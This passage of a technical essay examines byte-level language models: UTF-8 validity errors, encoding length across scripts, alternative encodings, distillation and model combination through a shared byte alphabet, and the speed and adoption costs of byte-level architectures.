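A byte-level model can output bytes that do not form valid text. UTF-8 stores the Korean syllable 강 ("gang") as 234, 176, 149. The first byte marks the start of a three-byte character, and the other two must be between 128 and 191.

| Bytes written | Result |
|---|---|
| 234, 176, 149 | 강 |
| 235, 176, 149 | 박 ("bak"), a different character |
| 234, 176, 65 | An invalid, unfinished character, then "A" |
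| 234, 176, 149, 128 | 강, then an invalid stray byte |

The two blocks are also common surnames, usually spelled Kang and Park in English, so if the first byte is off by one, a person's name can change without visible damage to the text.

Programs often show a replacement symbol for invalid bytes, but some stop with an error. A test in the Firefox source code, available on Searchfox, covers the error case. Its model always writes a complete Chinese character followed by the stray byte 128, and the conversion to text fails.

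Subword models can already produce invalid text. Firestone and colleagues prove that a model can do this whenever its vocabulary contains an entry that is not valid text by itself, because the model can output that entry alone. Every model family they classify has such entries. Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 use byte-level BPE, while Llama 2, Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma use byte fallback.

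Switching to bytes would change how many chances a model has to make an error when writing a character. A subword model can write a common Chinese character in one step, but a byte-level model usually needs three, and any of them can go wrong. However, the byte-level model is also trained far more on writing bytes, which may make an error at each step less likely.

Moon and colleagues found signs that models complete characters from bytes more reliably when they have had more practice. They gave models a sentence and the first bytes of a character, then checked whether the models finished the character correctly. The characters were among the more common ones missing from the vocabulary of the researchers' own small model. Llama 2 7B, with 32,000 vocabulary entries, succeeded 33.1% of the time, while Llama 3.2 3B, with 128,256 entries, succeeded 1.0% of the time. They suggest that models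 with small vocabularies have to spell out characters byte by byte more often in training. By that reasoning a byte-level model should do better still, but they did not test one.

Their paper also reports that in the small model with byte fallback, which has a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, valid output took about twice as much training to settle as perplexity, 4.2 billion tokens compared with 2.1 billion. These figures apply only to prompts that contained nothing but the first bytes of a character. When a sentence came before those bytes, validity settled sooner than perplexity.

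A filter can prevent invalid output by blocking every byte that UTF-8 does not allow at that position, but it cannot choose the right character. At the end of training, Moon and colleagues' model completed 60.3% of characters correctly when it had a sentence for context. In 51 of the failures, it wrote the wrong bytes even though it gave the correct ones a higher probability. UTF-8 allowed the bytes it wrote every time, so the filter would not have corrected any of these errors.

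Some character errors come from the programs that run the models. Firestone and colleagues describe a bug in Hugging Face's software for running language models. The software converted each token to text as soon as it arrived, which damaged characters split between tokens. Three other widely used programs, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang, had similar problems.

SynCode, a tool that makes a model's output follow a grammar, crashed on all 100 tasks that asked for an emoji. It stopped crashing once its developers made it check bytes instead of characters. Such bugs can affect very different models in the same way. They would affect more text from byte-level models, because these models output every non-ASCII character as multiple separate bytes.

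### Unequal encoding lengths

UTF-8 needs more bytes per character in some scripts than in others, but subword tokenizers also need more tokens for some languages than for others. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026) compares how many tokens or bytes 203 languages need, relative to English, for the same sentences. Inequality between languages, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 if every language needs the same number), was 0.218 for a 32,000-entry vocabulary trained on 101 languages and 0.208 for plain UTF-8 bytes.

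Bytes therefore make the pattern of inequality in sequence length between languages the same for every developer, though they don't make the inequality worse on average. A developer who trains a tokenizer can shorten Chinese sequences by including more Chinese text, but a developer who uses UTF-8 bytes doesn't have this option. When Kim and Jung capped the amount of tokenizer training text per language, the average Chinese, Japanese or Korean sentence went from 42 tokens to 59.

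Converted models can inherit a larger imbalance from their parent models. Kim found that text in 17 languages, mostly from South and Southeast Asia, needs 2.7 times as many bytes per character as English, but that Bwen-8B divides it into 6.2 times as many patches, close to the ratio of 6.1 for its parent's tokens. These ratios do not directly measure unfairness, because a character does not carry the same amount of meaning in every language.

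With a longer encoding, less text fits into a model's input, but the model's predictions do not necessarily get worse. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (Jang, Arnett and Blevins, 2026) compared 16 encodings in small models, each trained on one of four languages. All models for a language were trained on the same text, about six billion characters.

Compact encodings gave significantly better results in Chinese and Korean, even though their shorter sequences meant fewer training steps. The encoding made little difference in Georgian and Tamil, although the longest sequences were roughly seven or eight times as long as the shortest. Jang and colleagues suspect that compactness matters when single characters carry a lot of meaning, as they do in Chinese.

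A weakness in Chinese and Korean is therefore a plausible example of case C, in which switching to bytes gives all models the same defect. This weakness would not necessarily outweigh the advantages of a good design. The two-stage H-Net predicted Chinese text better than a subword model, even though it takes UTF-8 bytes as input.

*When Tokenizers Fail* (2026) identifies another difficulty in non-Latin scripts, where bytes are much smaller than the words a model has to label in tasks such as identifying nouns and verbs. The paper's method groups bytes into word-like chunks and improved this kind of labelling by up to 13.3%, so grouping may reduce this problem with the encoding.

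### Alternatives to UTF-8

Developers can use encodings other than UTF-8 inside a model. UTF-16, another standard encoding, stores most characters in two bytes, which shortens Chinese text but doubles the length of English. Kim and Jung's Universal Byte-Level Encoding (UBE) keeps UTF-8 for characters that take one or two bytes and uses UTF-16 for the rest. "GPU性能" ("GPU performance") takes nine units in UTF-8, ten in UTF-16 and seven in UBE.

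UBE needs 512 symbols instead of 256 so that each symbol identifies its encoding. It shortened byte sequences by 29% to 33% in all 39 languages written mostly in three-byte characters and did not lengthen them in any other language tested. For byte-level models, Kim and Jung measured only input length. They also trained subword models with UBE, which performed about as well as models with ordinary byte-level BPE.

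Jang and colleagues argue that developers should choose an encoding for each language. One of their encodings numbers the characters of a single script as compactly as possible. It can represent each of the 11,172 Korean syllable blocks with three units of 23 possible values, because three such units have 23³, or 12,167, combinations. Text in other scripts stays in UTF-8.

Byte order can matter as well as the number of bytes. UTF-16 can put either byte of a character first. The high byte usually identifies a section of Unicode, and the low byte identifies a character within it. The table gives more of Kim's results for boundary predictors that could see only one unit ahead. The first results column shows the error in separating written characters in scripts such as Devanagari. In Korean and Chinese, the predictors had to reproduce a subword tokenizer's cuts between characters.

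| Encoding | Devanagari and similar scripts | Korean, errors per 1,000 characters | Chinese, errors per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 | 8.76% | 54.4 | 159.9 |
| UBE, high byte first | 8.62% | 25.4 | 121.2 |
| UBE, low byte first | 0.06% | 14.7 | 103.5 |

Putting the low byte first nearly removes the ambiguity in the first group of scripts, but it creates other ambiguities. For example, an invisible joining character and one Devanagari letter share a low byte even though they come from different sections of Unicode. Two models with different byte orders could therefore misplace boundaries in different texts.

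New encodings can also introduce defects. In Kim and Jung's audit, MYTE, which gives common word parts their own byte codes, failed to exactly restore 17,418 of the 1,155,724 inputs.

According to Kim and Jung, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 uses UTF-16 with the high byte first, instead of UTF-8, for byte fallback. If developers of byte-level models also chose different encodings, premise 4 would be weaker, because differences in encoding would replace some of the variety that vocabularies now provide.

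Using different byte encodings would probably replace only a small part of the variety that different tokenizers provide. People design encodings by hand, while software builds a tokenizer's vocabulary from training text, so many developers would probably share a few encodings. UTF-8 is also the obvious default, since 98.5% of websites use it. Even a model using UBE would receive almost the same bytes for English as a UTF-8 model. Different encodings would therefore add the most variety in scripts such as Chinese and Devanagari, and very little in English.

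### Verdict on each failure

In the table, "common" means that models from different developers would tend to have the failure on similar inputs.

| Failure | Vocabulary-specific before? | Present in byte-level models? | Common to all of them? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained word pieces | Yes | No, if trained on bytes from the start; possible after conversion | No | Design; conversions untested |
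| Prompt boundary problem | Partly: the vocabulary decides which prompts | No with single bytes or incremental patches | No | Design; one demonstration |
| Hidden spelling | No | Not in English; yes inside Korean blocks | Yes, where it remains | Design; CUTE for English |
| Fragmentation | Partly: the vocabulary decides which words | Reduced, but patches can still shift | Only with similar boundary rules | Measured, mixed results |
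| Gaps in knowledge and learned misconceptions | No | Yes | Only where training data overlap | Indirect measurements |
| Unusual Unicode styling | No | Yes | Yes, unless developers convert the text first | Measured |
| Invalid UTF-8 output | No, since most subword models can produce it | Possible, but a filter can prevent it | Yes, without a filter | Proof; measured only in subword models |
| Unused byte values | No | Yes, but valid text cannot trigger them | Yes, with UTF-8 | Design |
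| Longer encoding of some scripts | Partly: lengths depend on the vocabulary | Yes | Yes, with UTF-8 | Lengths measured; effect varies by language |
| Ambiguous first bytes | No | Yes, if the boundary rule sees only one byte ahead | Yes, with UTF-8 and such a rule | Measured for boundaries, not answers |

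## How a common byte alphabet eases copying between models

A switch to bytes could also make models more alike by making it easier to copy one model's behavior into another. Developers often do this through distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, called the teacher. Distillation is simplest when both models choose from the same list of outputs, so different vocabularies hinder copying between model families. A shared byte alphabet would remove this obstacle. If many developers then copied the same few teachers, their models might inherit the same mistakes.

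### What distillation compares

Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. A teacher also provides a probability for every other token, so the student gets more information at each position. A common measure of the difference between the two models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p_T(v) log₂ (p_T(v) / p_S(v)),

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to entry v. Suppose there are only two entries. If the teacher gives them 0.75 and 0.25 and the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.19 bits. It falls to zero when the student matches the teacher.

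The sum only makes sense if every entry exists in both vocabularies and the two models predict at the same positions. If the teacher splits "lowest" into "low" + "est" and the student splits it into "lo" + "west", the teacher's second prediction comes after "low" and the student's comes after "lo".

The predictions of two byte-level models can be compared directly on the same text. Both models assign probabilities to the same 256 values, and both predict each byte from the same preceding bytes, even if they group those bytes into different patches.

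### From token probabilities to byte probabilities

Nearly all of today's teachers are subword models, so a byte-level student needs their predictions converted to predictions over bytes. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the conversion with the word "Tiramisu", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into "T", "iram" and "isu". After "iram", the teacher in the example assigns probabilities to tokens that begin with "is".

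| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| isu | 0.5 |
| isk | 0.125 |
| is | 0.125 |

The probability of the first byte is easy to find by summing the teacher's probabilities for all tokens that begin with that byte. Later bytes can be harder. When the student has to predict the byte after "is", the tokens "isu" and "isk" determine that byte, but the token "is" does not. The byte after it depends on the teacher's next prediction, which the teacher has not yet made.

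The approximate method, called Marginalize-It, ignores the token "is" and rescales the other two. The letter "u" gets 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8 and "k" gets 0.2. This would be right only if "u" also followed the token "is" 80% of the time. But a tokenizer that has an entry for "isu" will usually use it, so "is" followed by "u" should be rare. The correct probability of "u" is therefore probably close to 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67.

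The other method, End-Of-Token, adds an end-of-token marker to the byte alphabet. The student then learns to predict "u" with probability 0.67, "k" with 0.17 and the marker with 0.17. The method is exact and needs only one run of the teacher. However, the student has to read and write a marker after every Llama 3 token. A teacher with another vocabulary would put the markers in different places, so the student still depends on its teacher's tokenizer.

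A third option is to run the teacher again to find out what follows "is". Phan and colleagues worked out the general rule in 2024. The probability of a string of bytes x is

P(x) = Σ P(t),

where the sum covers every sequence of tokens t that the tokenizer could produce and that spells out x, with the last token allowed to run past the end. In their example, "yummy" could be the start of "yum" + "my", "yum" + "myu" or "yum" + "m" + "yum". The probability that byte b comes next is then P(xb) / P(x), where xb is the string with b added.

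The calculation is practical only because the tokenizer never produces most of the possible splits of a text. Hayase and colleagues estimated how many tokens the model would have to process for random strings of 100 characters, which take 23.5 tokens on average. Checking every possible split would require about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens, while their program, ByteSampler, needs only 24.2 because it discards splits that the tokenizer would never make. When they converted OLMo 2 1B this way, its prediction error on English text was 0.87 bits per character, compared with 0.85 for the original model.

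### Distillation through a temporary byte layer

Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, use bytes as a common format between two subword models, a teacher and a student. They convert the teacher's probabilities to bytes with a fast approximation that follows at most ten ways of splitting the text at a time. They also give the student a second output layer, which predicts up to ten bytes from each token position. During training, the student learns to predict the next token, the next byte and the teacher's byte probabilities. The researchers then remove the extra layer, and the student generates tokens as before.

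They tested this with a math version of Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher and Google's Gemma 2 2B as the student. The table shows percent accuracy on two sets of math problems, with MATH being the harder set.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 87.3 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 10.6 |
| Student, ordinary training on the same data | 59.3 | 22.4 |
| Student, approximate likelihood matching | 61.6 | 19.0 |
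| Student, distillation through bytes | 62.6 | 20.1 |

Approximate likelihood matching, an earlier method, compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same stretches of text. Distillation through bytes scored slightly higher than this method on both tests, but by less than one standard error. On MATH, ordinary training without teacher probabilities scored highest. These results are therefore weak evidence that bytes improve copying, and every student still scored far below the teacher.

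Singh and colleagues also used distillation to replace the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 3B, with the original model as the teacher. When they switched to Qwen2's tokenizer, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell only from 60.5% to 58.3%, but the instruction-following score fell from 66.3% to 30.6%. When they switched to single bytes, MMLU accuracy fell to 39.1%, and no competing method reached 40%. Bolmo lost much less on multiple-choice questions, but it has a new encoder and decoder, while Singh and colleagues made only small adjustments to the main network.

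### The predicted advantage of byte students

Marathe and colleagues trained students with 1.28 billion parameters in their main layers from scratch on up to a trillion bytes of text, using Llama 3 8B as the teacher. They also trained versions without a teacher for comparison, then fitted curves to the results and extended them to unlimited computation. The table gives the predicted average accuracy on six tests, in percent.

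| Alphabet | No teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Bytes | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| Bytes with end-of-token markers | 51.6 | 52.4 |

The prediction that byte students will do "up to 4%" better comes from comparing the distilled byte model with markers, at 52.4%, to the distilled token model, at 48.4%. But the byte model with markers reaches 51.6% without a teacher, so distillation adds only 0.8 points. For the byte model without markers, distillation slightly lowers the predicted accuracy. Most of the four-point advantage more likely comes from extra computation, since the byte student with markers uses about 6.3 times as much as the token student to train on the same text.

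No model in the study reached these accuracies, and the token students were ahead at the smaller computing budgets. According to the fitted curves, the byte student with markers would match the token student's best possible accuracy after about 5.5 trillion bytes of text, more than five times as much as in the longest training run.

The curves also depend on the learning rate. At the rate used for the table, the predicted limit on prediction error for the model with markers is 0.889 bits per byte without a teacher and 0.898 with one. At twice that rate, the order reverses, with limits of 0.917 without a teacher and 0.907 with one. Distillation helped within the budgets that Marathe and colleagues tested, but the extrapolation is too uncertain to show whether it would keep helping byte students.

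A firmer advantage of bytes is that a model's full set of probabilities takes less space to store. Storing the probability of every entry in Llama 3's vocabulary for two trillion tokens of text would take about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, so researchers usually keep only the few hundred largest values at each position. A full set of byte probabilities has about 260 values per position, or 1,170 for an average token of 4.5 bytes. Marathe and colleagues calculated that this takes about the same space as the 600 largest token probabilities, because each of those must be stored with a label identifying its token. Without end-of-token markers, one stored set of byte probabilities could train any byte-level student.

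### A proposal for a shared standard

Mykola Haltiuk of AGH University of Krakow wants developers to adopt bytes as a common standard because this would make copying between models easier. His position paper, *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, focuses mainly on languages such as Ukrainian, which have good teacher models but few examples of instructions and reasoning. Someone adapting a model to Ukrainian can keep its original tokenizer, which makes it easy to learn from teachers with the same tokenizer but splits Ukrainian words into many pieces. A better tokenizer would produce fewer pieces, but the model could no longer learn as easily from those teachers.

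Haltiuk hypothesizes that a byte-level model could learn a teacher's skills while keeping its own patch boundaries, or change its boundaries while keeping its skills. Bolmo is a convenient test case because its output alphabet has two symbols for each byte, one with a patch boundary and one without. If "w" has a probability of 0.3 without a boundary and 0.2 with one, its total probability is 0.5. A student could match the teacher's total without matching how it is split between the two symbols.

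To check whether boundaries stay put, Haltiuk defines the boundary divergence between two models as

1 − F₁ = 1 − 2C / (A + B),

where A and B are the numbers of cuts each model makes and C is the number they share. For the phrase "See the lowest price", where one entropy rule made five cuts and another made three of the same five, the divergence is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. A value of 0 would mean identical cuts, and a value of 1 would mean none in common.

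Haltiuk's preliminary measurements found the clearest differences between models with SentencePiece tokenizers and models with BPE tokenizers. Bolmo split text in nearly the same places as the tokenizer it had learned to copy. Haltiuk describes these results without giving the values. They suggest that a byte-level model can learn a chosen set of boundaries, but not that it can change them without losing skills.

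Haltiuk proposes two experiments to test that, but has not yet run them. The first would distil one Bolmo model into another and compare the student's boundaries before and after. The second would change a model's boundaries while training it to keep its original predictions. He expects the second to be harder, because new boundaries change the input to the large model.

If the first experiment succeeded, models could share knowledge, and perhaps mistakes, while still dividing text differently. If the second succeeded, developers could also adopt the same boundaries more easily. Because UTF-8 favours Latin scripts, Haltiuk is not committed to it and asks what the best common alphabet would be.

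### Copying without a common alphabet

A student can also learn from text that its teacher generated. The student's own tokenizer splits this text, so the teacher's vocabulary doesn't matter. But the text contains only one choice at each position. In the "Tiramisu" example, the student could learn from "isu" but not that the teacher also gave "isk" a probability of 0.125, unless it was trained on many samples of the same passage.

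For many of the strongest models, the only practical way to copy them is to train on the text they generate, because companies that keep a model's weights private rarely let outsiders see its full output probabilities. Unless they change this policy, switching to bytes would not make these models easier to copy.

Open models provide full probabilities, and researchers have developed several ways to compare them across vocabularies. One earlier method, GOLD, pairs entries that have the same text and matches the rest by rank, so the teacher's most probable unmatched entry is paired with the student's. This works badly for numbers. Llama 3 has single tokens for all 1,100 numerals of two or three digits, but Qwen3 splits them into digits, so the token "201" has no partner. Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) report in *X-Token* that a Llama student scored only 2.6% on GSM8K after learning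 from a Qwen3 teacher this way, compared with 12.9% after learning from a weaker teacher that shared its tokenizer.

*X-Token* connects "201" to the tokens "2", "0" and "1", with most of the weight on the first. With an OLMo 2 student, this raised the GSM8K score from 4.1% to 32.8%. Much of the harm from different vocabularies therefore came from matching them poorly. *X-Token* also combines several teachers, which improved average accuracy by 1.3 points over the best single teacher. Other researchers are still developing alternatives, such as *CSD* (2026), which compares continuations that spell the same text under both vocabularies and uses one training objective for every pair of tokenizers.

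*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to removing the obstacle without a byte-level model. Its method gives each teacher token's probability to the longest student token whose bytes match the start of the teacher token. If the student's vocabulary contains "is" but nothing longer that starts with "is", the student's "is" receives the probabilities of all three tokens from the earlier example, a total of 0.75. Under a simplified account of how the student's tokenizer splits text, the result is exact at more than 99% of training positions.

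The experiments used one small student, Qwen3.5-2B, and three teachers. On six math and programming tests, the method scored 3.7 to 6.6 points higher than the best competing method. It also did better on average than training on the teachers' written answers. The table shows how similarly each teacher and the student split text (1 means identically) and how much of the gap between them the method closed.

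| Teacher | Similarity of splits | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 33.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.87 | 43.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.81 | 34.4% |

The student learned as much from the two teachers built by other companies as from the one in its own family. This is not a controlled comparison, because the teachers also differ in ability, but it shows no sign that a different vocabulary is still a serious obstacle.

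Exact matching can also copy the way the teacher's tokenizer groups characters. Tokenizers group the spaces in program code differently, and for one pair of models, learning the teacher's grouping cut the share of correct programs from 49% to 9%. Wang, Yuan and colleagues solved this by leaving out positions where the student's token contained only spaces or tabs. Two byte-level models that write every space separately would not need this correction.

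### Combining models

The same conversion lets people combine different models. Hayase and colleagues converted the predictions of three subword models to bytes and averaged them before choosing each byte. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 97.4 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 97.8 |
| DROP (reading and calculation) | 47.0 | 40.9 | 29.9 | 47.9 |
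| Jeopardy (trivia) | 27.4 | 32.7 | 26.4 | 34.7 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 72.7 | 62.8 | 51.0 | 75.5 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 84.5 | 80.2 | 69.4 | 83.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 38.9 | 53.5 | 44.3 | 52.6 |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 68.9 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 71.9 |

The combination beat the best single model on five of the seven tasks, though by less than a point on two of them. Phan and colleagues had similar results in 2024 with larger models. Averaging the two best models for each test improved on the better one by 0.4 to 2.0 points on four tests of knowledge and everyday reasoning, and by 3.7 points on one of two programming tests. On GSM8K, where one model was more than 20 points ahead of the other, averaging lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 55.8%.

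Averaging two identical models would change nothing, so these improvements depend on the models making different errors. A common alphabet can therefore help people benefit from diversity among models as well as reduce that diversity. But both studies used ordinary subword models, so people can already combine models this way without a general switch to bytes.

Hayase and colleagues also used byte predictions to transfer one model's instruction training to another without further training. They took the difference between the raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, of an instruction-trained OLMo 2 1B and its untrained version, and added it to the scores of Llama 3.1 8B:

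new scores = Llama + (instruction-trained OLMo − original OLMo).

Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, compared with 51.9% for the small instruction-trained model. Such copying could spread behaviors learned in one company's instruction training to other model families, but it also works with existing vocabularies.

### The effect of the alphabet itself

A common byte alphabet would probably let developers copy little that they can't copy already. It makes no difference to training on written answers, which is the main way to learn from closed models. For open models, it would replace a conversion that is already exact at nearly every position, and remove the special treatment that numbers and spaces now require. It would also make teacher models' probabilities easier to store and share.

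The larger effect could come from more developers choosing to copy. If four companies distil from the same open teacher, six pairs share a teacher. If easier copying persuaded two more companies to join them, there would be 15 pairs. How likely this is depends on how much the remaining inconvenience of copying now discourages developers, which nobody seems to have measured.

None of these studies appears to report whether students make the same mistakes as their teachers or as one another. Their scores measure how many answers are right, and a student that closes a third of the gap to its teacher may still make different mistakes. Researchers could test this by using one teacher to train students from two model families, first on the teacher's written answers, then by distillation across vocabularies, and finally with byte-level versions of the students. They could measure how often the students'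 errors agree before and after each kind of training. If agreement rose by the same amount each time, the increase would come from sharing a teacher rather than an alphabet.

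## What byte-level models cost and who uses them

A common byte alphabet can make models more alike only if many developers adopt it. Few have so far, though the fifth premise of the argument is that many will.

### What current models read

In December 2025, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading language models still relied exclusively on subword tokenization. Several models released since then do too. Tang and colleagues tested the subword vocabularies of Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 entry by entry, and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 uses bytes only for characters missing from its vocabulary.

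Closed models are harder to check because their developers disclose little about how they process text. LMU Munich gives an example from October 2026 in which the model behind ChatGPT splits "LMU München" into "LM", "U" and "München". The evidence for recent versions of Anthropic's Claude is less direct. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a price of $25 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. Pricing by the token suggests a subword model but doesn't prove it, since a company could run a byte-level model and count tokens with a tokenizer only for billing. No leading laboratory appears to have announced a byte-level flagship model.

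Google researchers published ByT5 in 2021 and Meta researchers published MegaByte in 2023, but both companies use subword vocabularies in their main models, such as Gemma 4 and Llama 3.

Minixhofer and colleagues suspect the usual research comparison is to blame. Researchers usually train new byte-level and subword models under the same conditions, and the byte-level model often does better. But the leading subword models keep improving through better data, architectures and later training, and a byte-level project cannot keep up without a large investment. Converting existing subword models to byte-level ones is their cheaper alternative, but it depends on subword models, so somebody would still have to build vocabularies.

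Some smaller developers release byte-level models. Aleph Alpha first fitted its word-based HAT design around Llama 3.1 8B and later trained a HAT model from scratch. In the company's own tests, the refined version beat Llama 3.1 8B on 67% of German benchmarks and matched it in English. Aleph Alpha also reports 40% less computation in German. Much of this reduction comes from the longer units, because fitting 40% more text into each position means about 29% fewer positions. The licence covers research and education, which limits how widely these models can be used.

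### Cartesia's claim of large savings

The best argument for a wider switch is Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I*, a post of 28 October 2026. Cartesia sells speech software and helped develop H-Net, so it is reporting on its own architecture. Cartesia reports that in controlled comparisons at several scales, improved one-stage H-Nets used computation up to three to five times as efficiently as subword Transformers. It also reports that an improved two-stage H-Net matched or beat an open Transformer with three billion parameters, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the computation.

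A fivefold gain in efficiency normally means that the less efficient model needs five times as much training computation to reach the same prediction error. With the same amount of computation, the difference in error can be much smaller. If error falls by 3.4% each time computation doubles, a fivefold gain lowers error by about 8%, and a threefold gain lowers it by about 5%.

At the same assumed rate, the H-Nets that Hwang and colleagues published in 2025 would have saved far less computation. A subword model would have needed about 6% more computation to match their one-stage model and about 50% more to match their two-stage model. These conversions are rough because real curves flatten differently, but Cartesia's new results would still be a large improvement on its old ones. The new results also contrast with those of Wang, Luo and colleagues, whose plain byte-level Transformers always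 did worse than subword models with the same training computation.

The comparison at three billion parameters is less controlled because the open model's developers made their own choices about data and training, and better data or training could explain some of the difference. The tenfold savings in text and computation are also largely the same saving, since the computation needed to train a model of a given size is roughly proportional to the amount of text.

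Even the controlled comparisons may slightly favour byte-level models. Most papers compare bits per byte at equal computation. In *H-Net*, an independent researcher who writes as main-horse calls this unfair to subword models. One problem is that the measure scores a subword model only on the tokenizer's own split of a text. The model also assigns some probability to other splits, such as "lo" + "west" for "lowest", so its real error is a little lower than the measured one. This could explain a fivefold saving only if the omitted probability were large.

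### What a tokenizer adds to training

A general switch to byte-level models would be unlikely if subword models owed their success to something only a vocabulary can provide. In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) looked for the source of that success by listing seven possible benefits of a tokenizer and adding each one separately to a plain byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters.

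| Possible benefit | How the researchers imitated it | Effect on prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| More text per training step | Added up the embeddings of every four bytes | Clear improvement |
| Information about where tokens end | Marked the last byte of each token | Clear improvement, but only with the marks present |
| Information about where tokens start | Marked the first byte of each token | Improvement, partly kept without the marks |
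| Distances measured in tokens | Gave all bytes in a token the same position number | Some improvement, with little lasting effect |
| A larger embedding table | Added 71 million parameters for short strings of bytes | Small improvement |
| Error averaged per token | Reweighted the training objective | Almost none |
| Predicting a whole token at once | Trained the model to output tokens | Worse |

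In the test of text per step, the model processed four bytes at each position for the first 50,000 of 100,000 training steps and single bytes after that. It therefore trained on 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 times as much text as the ordinary byte-level model, with about the same computation. It overtook the ordinary model soon after switching to single bytes and stayed ahead.

The marks at the ends of tokens help partly because they carry information about the text that follows. In Llama 3's tokenizer, which supplied the marks, a space can come only after the end of a token, so a mark makes a space more likely and the absence of a mark rules one out. Tokenizers get this information by looking ahead, which also causes the prompt boundary problem. Marks at the starts of tokens carry no information about later bytes, but a model trained with them still predicted better after the researchers removed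 them.

BLT and H-Net provide the two most useful benefits of tokenization, shorter sequences and sensible boundaries, without a fixed vocabulary. This makes a switch to bytes more plausible. But if word-like boundaries help every model, developers have a reason to choose similar ones, and their models would then group bytes more similarly. Gigant and colleagues used only one tokenizer's boundaries, so their results do not show how much the exact choice of boundaries matters.

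The experiments used only English text and tested the benefits one at a time. Some benefits may overlap, and boundaries could matter more or less in languages that form words differently.

### Slow output

Working in single bytes slows a model most when it generates text. *Unweight*, by Galicer, Nikulin and Branch, explains that a model has to read all of its parameters from memory to generate each token. On Nvidia's H100 processors, the calculating units can process data nearly 600 times faster than memory can deliver it. To generate the same English text, a plain byte-level model would have to read its parameters about four times as often as a token-based model of the same size.

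Models that group bytes avoid most of this, because only the small decoder runs for every byte. Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, estimate the gigabytes that a model reads from memory as

2 × [N_decoder × P_decoder + N_large × (P_encoder + P_large)],

where each N is a number of runs and each P is a number of parameters in billions. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes two bytes.

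The larger BLT model has 2.82 billion parameters in its main network, 0.16 billion in its decoder and 0.026 billion in its encoder. To write 1,000 bytes in patches of four, it runs the decoder 1,000 times and the main network and encoder 250 times each. At two bytes per parameter, it reads 2 × (160 + 711.5) = 1,743 gigabytes of weights. A subword model with an equally large main network and four-byte tokens would read about 1,410 gigabytes, not counting its output table, so BLT reads up to 24% more.

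In Ai2's reported measurements, Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for a subword model whose tokens are as long as Bolmo's patches. At those speeds, a 4,000-byte answer would take 32 seconds with Bolmo and about 27 with the subword model. Developers can make Bolmo faster by lengthening its patches.

Kallini and colleagues propose three ways to make BLT faster.

| Method | How the model writes | Estimated reduction in memory reading, compared with BLT | Loss of quality |
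|---|---|---|---|
| BLT-D | Fills in a block of 4, 8 or 16 bytes over a few steps | Over 50%; 87–92% with 16-byte blocks | Larger with longer blocks |
| BLT-DV | Drafts a block in the same way, then checks it with the whole model | Up to 81% | Smaller |
| BLT-S | Lets the small decoder draft past the end of a patch, then checks the draft | Up to 77% | None |

BLT-S loses no quality because it keeps a drafted byte only if the whole model would have predicted the same one. BLT-D learns to fill in several missing bytes at once, which also affects its ordinary predictions. With 16-byte blocks, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 37.1% on MMLU and from 75.0% to 69.1% on HellaSwag.

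These reductions are estimates of memory use, not measured times. The formula suits a system with few users, because a busy server can answer many requests each time it reads the parameters. The largest reductions also exceed what the formula gives for four-byte patches. Even if BLT-D filled each 16-byte block in a single step, it would read 376 gigabytes for 1,000 bytes, a reduction of 78%. Ordinary BLT must therefore have run its large model more often than once every four bytes in the tests, or written longer answers, and either would make the new methods look better.

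Owodunni and colleagues measured speed directly, on a model with only 373 million parameters. Their method predicts the first byte of a patch in the usual way and drafts the following bytes in parallel. It keeps a drafted byte if the model gives it a probability of at least 90%, which happened about half the time. On three of four tasks, no other method in the comparison was both faster and more accurate. The comparison included only byte-level methods, so it does not show whether the model can match a subword model's speed.

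### Software, prices and scale

A model that needs less computation is not always faster in use. Aleph Alpha warns that the speed of its models depends heavily on software and hardware. For good performance, users have to install the company's modified version of the program vLLM, which was still under development when the models were released. A large company could afford to write such software, but smaller ones might wait until the standard programs support byte-level models.

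Companies would also have to decide what unit to charge for. mT5's tokenizer averages 4.1 bytes per token, so $25 per million tokens equals about $6.10 per million bytes. If a company applied that rate to every language, a text of one million mT5 tokens would cost $55 instead of $25 in Khmer, where tokens contain more bytes, and $15 in Maltese, where they contain fewer. Companies could avoid these changes by charging per patch or setting different rates for different languages, so pricing is only a minor obstacle.

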